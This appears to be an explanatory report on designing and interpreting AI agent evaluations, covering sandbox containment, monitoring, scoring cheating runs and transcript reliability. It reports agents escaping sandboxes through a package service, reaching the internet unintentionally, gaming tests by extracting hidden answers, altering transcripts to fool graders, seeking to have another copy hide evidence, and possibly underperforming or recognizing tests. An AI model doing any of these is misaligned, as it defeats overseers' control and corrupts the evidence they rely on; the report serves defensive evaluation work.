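A benchmark that closes all these routes can't show whether an agent would copy an answer or alter a test if it could, because the agent never gets the chance. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a company's code wants to know this.

This is a good reason to run a second test, but not to leave loopholes in the first. A test of *ability* measures what an agent can do by the intended means, while a test of *propensity* measures how often it takes another route when one is available. A benchmark with loopholes mixes the two. Suppose agent A can repair 80 of 100 bugs but copies the fix for 30 of those 80. Agent B can repair only 50 and copies the fix for another 30. Both score 80 on this benchmark. With the fixes out of reach, A would still score 80 and B would score 50. A propensity test would show that both copied the fix 30 times.

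Evaluators can't infer one result from the other, since attempts to cheat did not clearly track capability in AISI's audit.

The two tests also need different conditions. To measure the most an agent can do, evaluators may turn off safety filters and push it to continue. A propensity test should use the prompts and safeguards of the intended deployment, because these change the behaviour it measures. Jain reports that attempts to exploit the test increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

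A propensity test also needs a reliable way to detect when the agent uses a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes planting shortcuts in a collection of text-based games so that software can detect their use with certainty, without a model interpreting transcripts. This method detects only the use of planted shortcuts, and an agent may avoid one because it recognises it as a trap.

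A hardened ability test can still give some evidence of propensity if evaluators log blocked attempts, as CAISI did with o4-mini's edits to test files. But if an agent looks for an answer key and finds nothing, evaluators still don't know whether it would have used one. The planted route in a propensity test should lead to a decoy rather than a real grader or the open internet, because AISI's lesson from July was that containment should not depend on an agent choosing to stay within its limits.

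## Isolation: from keeping tests repeatable to containing the agent

Programmers isolate ordinary tests mainly so they can trust the results. Suppose one test of the sorting function saves a list to a file and a second test reads it. The second test passes when it runs after the first and fails when it runs alone, although the function hasn't changed. Programmers usually fix this by giving each test fresh files and data and deleting them afterwards. The tests can then run in any order, or all at once, with the same results.

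Isolating a test can also protect people outside it. An online shop's programmers don't want a test to charge a real credit card, so they replace the payment service with a stand-in. They know which services to replace because they can find them in the program's code. But an agent chooses its actions during the run, so nobody can list in advance everything it might contact.

An agent test therefore needs *containment* as well as repeatability. If the agent reaches the grader, the score may be meaningless. If it reaches other runs, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board, runs that should be independent can affect each other's results. The agent could also harm the organisation hosting the test, or outsiders who don't know about the test.

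A repeatable test doesn't necessarily contain the agent, because an evaluator can rebuild an identical container before every run and still leave it connected to the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, therefore defines a test harness to include the controls that constrain the agent and the monitoring that observes it. By contrast, the harness for a sorting function only has to run the function and check its output.

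### Layers of containment

No single barrier is enough against a capable agent, so evaluators combine several.

| Layer | Failure it addresses | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the machine | The agent takes over the computer that runs its sandbox | OpenAI's agents gained control of the virtual machine around their test |
| Outbound network rules | The agent contacts outsiders | Anthropic's agents had an internet connection that nobody intended |
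| Separation of shared services | Runs affect each other, or a service offers an indirect way out | OpenAI's agents used a package service for both |
| Limited credentials | The agent uses access rights that it doesn't need | Many OpenAI workloads shared one login to that service |
| Live monitoring | Harm continues after another layer has failed | AISI noticed its incident three days after it began |
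| Authority to stop a run | Staff see a warning but let the run continue | OpenAI's staff did so in June |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the first three layers depend on each other. According to OpenAI, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there, but the company's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which had connections that the sandbox lacked.

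OpenAI had tried to secure that service days earlier by removing the shared login from new research workloads and restricting the requests that agents could make. The agents still breached it through a previously unknown flaw. Fixing known flaws is therefore not enough if an agent that breaches one service gains access to everything that service can reach.

In its plan of action, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox, a service or a whole cluster of machines. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and a separate set around the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored web content for specific needs. OpenAI lists all these measures under "Changes made"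 but describes some of them as still in progress.

The two sets of controls have to be independent to be worth much more than one. Suppose an agent can defeat each of them in 1 of 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance of defeating both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If the same stolen administrator login opens both, the chance is still about 1 in 100.

The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, so that a login copied by one agent soon stops working for the next agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets rules for outside partners, allows a sandbox only one external connection, to the service that runs the model. The keys to that service must stay outside the sandbox.

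### Monitoring a run and stopping it

Reading transcripts after an incident can explain it but can't prevent it. AISI caught its incident with general security monitoring, which was not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to recognise unexpected internet access and attempts to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

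A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can inherit the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents it had studied in depth, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning after the run would have missed Mythos 5's malicious software package, because that reasoning led them to classify the surroundings as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Anthropic's partners must therefore monitor the agent's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning, because a record of a connection to an outside address doesn't depend on what the agent believed about it. They must also tell the monitor what the exercise permits.

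Single actions can also look harmless when the run as a whole is not. OpenAI has built a monitor that checks the entire run for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session. When a monitor is used in training, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to reduce this incentive.

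An alert is useful only if someone is authorized to act on it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the security, safety and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building tools to halt every run of a given task or type of agent, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It plans to specify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and restart. Some pauses will interrupt harmless runs, but an evaluator can repeat an interrupted test.

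### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a control

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access. This statement did not block access, and it gave Claude a reason to mistake real websites for replicas.

Anthropic now asks partners to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false. The prompt must also specify the permitted targets and actions. AISI says it gave agents no rules for using the internet in its July test because such rules had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

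But an instruction works only if the model follows it. In *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance*, Ivanov (2025) gave models an impossible quiz in a sandbox, told them they were being observed and instructed them not to cheat. Some consistently cheated anyway. Ozer and Nti got much better results with an instruction that offered agents an acceptable alternative, so good wording is worth the effort, but it can't replace a network rule because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which models will follow it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget that "instruction is not containment", and the Australian guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

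### Checking the boundary before each run

A network rule can be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic attributes the open connection in its first three incidents to a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

Checking the configuration only when the system is new isn't enough, because settings change and often differ between tests. At OpenAI, some workloads were supposed to run without internet access, while others needed a browser or software packages. Anthropic now requires partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge is solvable.

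The check also has to cover indirect routes, which means checking every service the sandbox can reach and what each of those services can reach in turn. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so an attempt to open an outside web page would have failed, and an evaluator might have concluded that the sandboxes were sealed.

Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test help check its sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm.

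Partners should ideally run this trial at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Suppose an agent would escape in 1 of 1,000 runs. The chance that 20 trial runs reveal no escape is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 98%

but the chance of at least one escape during 2,000 evaluation runs is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A short trial can therefore expose an obvious weakness but provides little evidence about rare escapes. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, but if agents can leave notes for each other, one escape may make the next much easier.

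### Pauses, restarts and a wider ban

Anthropic had already begun a company-wide security effort in April 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the company says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as the only defence.

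After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts of internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox's boundary to reach forbidden external resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. By August 31, cybersecurity evaluations had resumed, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review.

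In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The August rules had covered cybersecurity tests, but an agent can submit a form during almost any web task.

After its own incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On October 1, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made these changes, which it describes as the first phase of the work, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations. Open internet access had been standard in AISI's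 cybersecurity tests, while its other evaluations already used detailed network controls, so the tests with the most dangerous tasks had the most open connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in the cybersecurity tests.

### Official guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the US administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing technical controls to detecting, stopping and reporting incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal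 government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for AI tests.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. So an evaluator can't dismiss an attack on a stranger's computer just because the prompt didn't forbid it. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming tests, which addresses what went wrong when OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

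The Australian guidance also recommends that operators test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance. This guidance complements advice on agents in everyday use that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In December, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute contributed to Canadian federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting damage, according to *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026).

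Evaluators do not have to follow the advice in these documents. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but the institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

### Realism and containment

AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Like OpenAI, it switched off the safety filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Developers use such results to choose a model's safeguards. If a sealed test underestimates a model, they may release it with safeguards that are too weak, putting the public at risk.

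The argument for sealed tests is that the same conditions make a failure more harmful. Anthropic argues that testing without safeguards is safe only with proper containment, and it now makes a sandbox without internet access the default for its partners. It also says that cybersecurity tests, which evaluators run thousands of times, reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

Internet access and safety filters are separate choices, and the greatest danger comes from combining an open connection with disabled filters.

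| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| **Sealed** | Least risk, but may understate what the model can do | Shows technical skill, with safety depending on the seal |
| **Open internet** | Closest to many customers' use | Closest to a skilled attacker, with the most potential for harm |

AISI chose the combination in the lower right, while Anthropic's partners ended up with it by mistake. Under Anthropic's new rules, a partner that needs internet access to test an unreleased model must first work out with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of bounds.

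Sealing a test off from the internet may reduce its realism less than expected, because CAISI's agents had mostly used the internet to install software, which evaluators can supply through a local service. Evaluators must protect that service as carefully as the sandbox, since OpenAI's package service was also a local substitute for the internet. A test of research on the live web is harder to seal, because stored pages can't fully reproduce the live web.

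Evaluators can also simulate the agent's whole environment. To test GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the computers, websites and people that the agent encounters. No action could affect the real world, even with the filters off. But a simulated server has only the weaknesses that the simulating model describes, so this method is better at showing what an agent would attempt than whether its attack would work. The agent may also recognise that it is in a simulation.

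For most tests of technical skill, a sealed sandbox with local tools is the better default, and anyone who wants to open it should have to justify doing so. Whether opening it is justified depends on the model as well as the task. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit this quickly enough as models became more capable. So evaluators have to decide again for each new model, even if the tasks and the sandbox stay the same.

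## Interpreting scores when the agent may have found another way

Even in a sealed sandbox, an agent may pass a test without using the ability the evaluators want to measure. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

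### Three results from the same runs

The results are *50% time horizons*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. It isn't how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Evaluators give the agent six attempts at each task and fit a curve to the results:

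P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing an eight-hour task.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
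|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR's estimated horizon for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

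The scoring matters so much because a strong agent's horizon depends on a few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of those (METR, 2026). If an agent passes nearly all of these long tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there is no data. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the two higher estimates. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

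METR did not consider even the lowest figure a robust measurement, because it depends on how many cheating runs the reviewers caught. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR concluded from benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond other leading models. Neither is a strong substitute for a measurement, since OpenAI has an interest in the result and the trend can't show whether this model departs from it.

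Time horizons are imprecise even when agents don't cheat. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

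In November 2026, METR published an update to its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks give the curve more data at the top end, but open-ended work often needs human graders. For example, METR's staff scored evaluations that models had designed and judged none of them useful.

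### What a pass shows

A pass is evidence of a skill only if models without the skill seldom pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can repair a certain kind of bug. A model with the skill passes the test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 5% of the time, by luck. After one pass, the probability that the model has the skill is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

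Now suppose the repository's history contains the fix, and 30% of the unskilled runs that would otherwise fail find it or some other route. An unskilled model then passes at a rate of

0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.335

and the probability after a pass falls to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.335) ≈ 0.73

A pass is now only 2.7 times as likely with the skill as without it, down from 18 times. The 30% is an assumption, and an evaluator who doesn't know the real figure can't tell how strongly a pass indicates the skill.

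Ten passes on one leaky task may be little better evidence than one, because an agent that found the fix in the history once will probably find it there again. If the runs were independent, a second pass would raise the probability from 0.73 to about 0.88. Passes on different tasks, with different possible leaks, are better evidence.

Reviewing transcripts can restore much of the evidence of skill that a pass loses when the test has a loophole. If reviewers catch 80% of the passes that used the loophole and never flag a legitimate one, an unskilled model gets an unflagged pass in about 10.7% of runs, and an unflagged pass raises the probability that the model is skilled to 0.89.

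Even when an agent passes by the intended route, its work may not be as good as the score suggests. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified repairs written by recent agents. This does not necessarily mean the agents exploited anything, since the tests checked less than a maintainer does.

### What a failure shows

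Other ways of passing the test weaken the evidence from a failure less than the evidence from a pass. With the same numbers, a failure lowers the probability that the agent has the skill from 0.5 to about 0.10 without the loophole and to about 0.13 with it.

Broken tasks weaken the evidence from a failure more, because a skilled model fails them too. If one task in five is impossible and there is no other route to a pass, the probability that a model has the skill after it fails is about 0.23. Confirming beforehand that a task is solvable therefore makes a failure on it more informative.

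A model can also fail a solvable task for reasons unrelated to skill, such as refusing, running out of tokens or working in an unsuitable scaffold. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens before accepting a result, and adjusts the scaffold on a separate, smaller set of tasks. Overly strict rules, like those CAISI relaxed for CVE-Bench, can also make a model look less able than it is.

A model might fail on purpose, for example if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. METR (2026) warns that capable models may deliberately underperform in evaluations, and uses automated monitors to look for this as well as cheating. After reviewing GPT-5's reasoning during testing, METR (2025) judged such underperformance unlikely. That evidence is useful, but it depends on the model writing down what it is doing.

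If a model passes nearly every task, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but could not establish one. The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, weaknesses that a high pass rate would not reveal.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

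Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and a monitor flags 10 of the passes as unintended solutions. Subtracting them leaves 50, but this is the right answer only if the monitor caught every case. If it detects 80% of unintended passes and raises no false alarms, the expected number is

10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5

which leaves about 47.5 intended passes. If the monitor detects only 40%, the same ten flags imply 25 unintended passes and leave 35. A report that gives the number of flags without the detection rate therefore sets an upper limit on the intended passes but no useful lower one.

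False alarms push the other way. If F is the number of flagged passes, P the number of passes, d the detection rate and f the share of honest passes that the monitor wrongly flags, the estimated number of unintended passes is

U = (F − f × P) ÷ (d − f)

The estimate depends heavily on the reviewing model's error rates, which Mohl and colleagues measured for two models. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of cases and wrongly flagged 16% of other runs. At those rates, ten flags among 60 passes imply fewer than one unintended pass, because false alarms alone would produce almost ten flags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%, so the same ten flags would imply about 19 unintended passes. If people have checked every flag, it is enough to divide the number of confirmed cases by the detection rate.

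The monitor's detection rate is itself an estimate. If a monitor catches 16 of 20 known cases, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If it then flags ten passes as unintended, the actual number could be anywhere from 11 to 18.

Known cases may also be easier to detect than unknown ones. AISI tested its monitor on cases that people had found by hand. If people and the monitor tend to miss the same subtle cases, this test makes the monitor look better than it is. AISI's manual checks of its published results have a similar limit, because people can only rule out what they can recognise.

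### How to score flagged runs

Each way of scoring a flagged run favours a different kind of agent. Suppose two agents can each solve the same 50 of 100 tasks. Agent A fails the other 50, while Agent B finds unintended solutions to 40 of them and fails 10. The monitor flags all 40.

| Flagged runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 50% |
| Left out | 50% | 83% |
| Count as successes | 50% | 90% |

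Leaving out the flagged runs favors Agent B, because it removes mostly tasks that B could not solve. B's 50 honest passes are then counted out of 60 tasks instead of 100. Something similar probably happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate rose from 11.3 to 71 hours when METR left out the cheating runs.

Counting flagged runs as failures gives the right answer for both agents here, but only because B never took a shortcut on a task it could solve. Real agents take shortcuts even on tasks they can solve. In Kouremetis and colleagues' tests, a strict prompt against shortcuts led to more clean passes, so the agents could have solved some of the tasks they had cheated on. This scoring method can therefore make a model look weaker than it is, which is a problem if developers use the score to choose its safeguards. It also favours models whose shortcuts escape the monitor. If the monitor missed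 8 of Agent B's 40 shortcuts, B would score 58% and rank above A.

Counting unintended solutions as successes measures whether an agent can pass by any available means. That can be of interest in cybersecurity, where attacking the scoring system may take as much skill as attacking the intended target. But the score then doesn't measure the skill the benchmark is named after, and a high score may reflect careless test design more than the model's ability.

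If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs. If they are common, it suggests adding an automatic check to the scoring that marks those runs as failures. Discarding two runs out of a thousand hardly changes the score, but discarding 40 out of 100 can reverse a ranking.

The best remedy is usually to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison. This shows whether the agent could have solved them without it, though the agent may find another loophole. Rerunning tasks also takes time. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes one to two weeks, including human review of flagged runs. Evaluators who can't rerun the tasks can still publish the score under all three methods, as METR did. Readers can then see how much the choice of method matters, and avoid relying on any one result if the three are far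 apart.

### What a clean record shows

Sometimes reviewers find no violations at all. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out how common an event could be even though nobody has seen it. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n. For 300 runs, the limit is about 1%, because

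0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred could still have a clean record in 300 runs, and it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million uses.

Even this limit assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that the runs are independent. If the monitor catches only 80% of cases, the limit rises to 1.25%. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations and the limit is nearly 10%.

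The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no exploits in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on its exploit rate. But the same model exploited 43% of the one-off tasks in Ghosh's experiment.

An agent that recognises tests creates a worse version of this problem. Suppose it takes forbidden shortcuts in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises every test, evaluators will see a clean record however many runs they add. If it recognises 90% of them, only about 30 of the 300 runs show its ordinary behaviour, and the chance that all 30 are clean is

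0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

The evaluator would then report a limit of 1% for a model with a true rate of 5%. Such recognition is becoming more likely. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* compared 19 evaluations of alignment with 36 of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its GPT-6 Astra results does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

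GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents from its own use of the model. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. This concern had some basis, as the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

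By itself, this argument would make any result hard to accept as good news, since both more and less cheating could be a cause for concern. But a fall in violations is more convincing if the developer did not penalise models for what they wrote in their reasoning, and if monitoring of real use shows a similar fall. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such penalties. It also says an ordinary test before release can't settle whether a fall is convincing, because an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

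### How far to trust a transcript

Most of these corrections depend on transcripts being accurate and complete. In the roughly 7% of transcripts that METR found altered after the Hugging Face attack, the recorded action or its result did not always match what had happened. These transcripts came from agents that had used the shared message board, where they could pass tools to each other, so 7% is not an estimate for ordinary evaluations.

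The alterations were crude tests, but METR's reviewing model still missed several, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR couldn't rule out subtler changes, since successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. It considers such changes unlikely, because it would have expected to also see some tampering that was more sophisticated than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery.

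The agents' written reasoning helped the investigators. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in altering their transcripts, and they often said plainly that they wanted to fool an automated grader. METR found that they showed no interest in altering the reasoning itself, apparently because they assumed the grader would not read it. Investigators can't count on future agents making the same assumption.

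Missing records were more common than altered ones. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of resets in the test environment, and some stopped early. METR compared the transcripts with its separate copy of the board's messages and estimates that they cover a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

Ordinary evaluations can use the same kind of check. Reviewers can use network logs and the grader's records, stored where the agent can't reach them, to check whether the actions in a transcript account for what happened outside it. They shouldn't rely on asking the agent instead, because models' accounts of their own cheating have proved unreliable. If part of a record is missing, reviewers should treat that part of the run as unknown rather than assume the agent didn't cheat.

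### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluators produced it. They need the exact model version, the scaffold, the prompt, the time and token limits, the safety filter settings, and what access the agent had to the internet and to tests. They also need to know what counted as an unintended solution, how many runs were flagged, who checked those runs, and how the evaluators scored them.

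CAISI recommends sharing transcripts as well, because outsiders may later find problems that the evaluators missed. The SWE-bench project publishes logs for its leaderboard entries, so when people discovered that agents could copy fixes from the version history, they could check which earlier results this had affected. Evaluators who want to keep their tasks secret can publish a representative sample, or at least describe how they reviewed the transcripts.

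Readers should also know how much control the developer had over the evaluation and the report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that it was unpaid, had access to the model for ten business days, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary.

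METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes further by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and by including a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on it. A progress report from METR (2025) covers two standards that could make such disclosures more consistent: STREAM, which concerns the rigour of evaluations, and AEF-1, which concerns an evaluator's independence, access and transparency.

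For the example with 60 passes, a short report might include the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs and passes | 100 runs on 100 tasks, 60 passes |
| Access | No internet, local package service, scoring tests hidden |
| Solvability | A known solution passed every task in the same sandbox |
| Flagged passes | 10, all confirmed by two people |
| Monitor's accuracy | Caught 16 of 20 known cases |
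| Estimated intended passes | 42 to 49 |
| Score with flagged runs as failures, left out, or as successes | 50%, 56%, 60% |
| Missing records | None, checked against network logs |
| Developer's role | Supplied the model, could remove confidential details, removed none |

The range of 42 to 49 reflects only the uncertainty about the monitor's detection rate. Chance variation over 100 runs would add several points in each direction, so a small lead over another model on this test would be weak evidence of a real difference between them.
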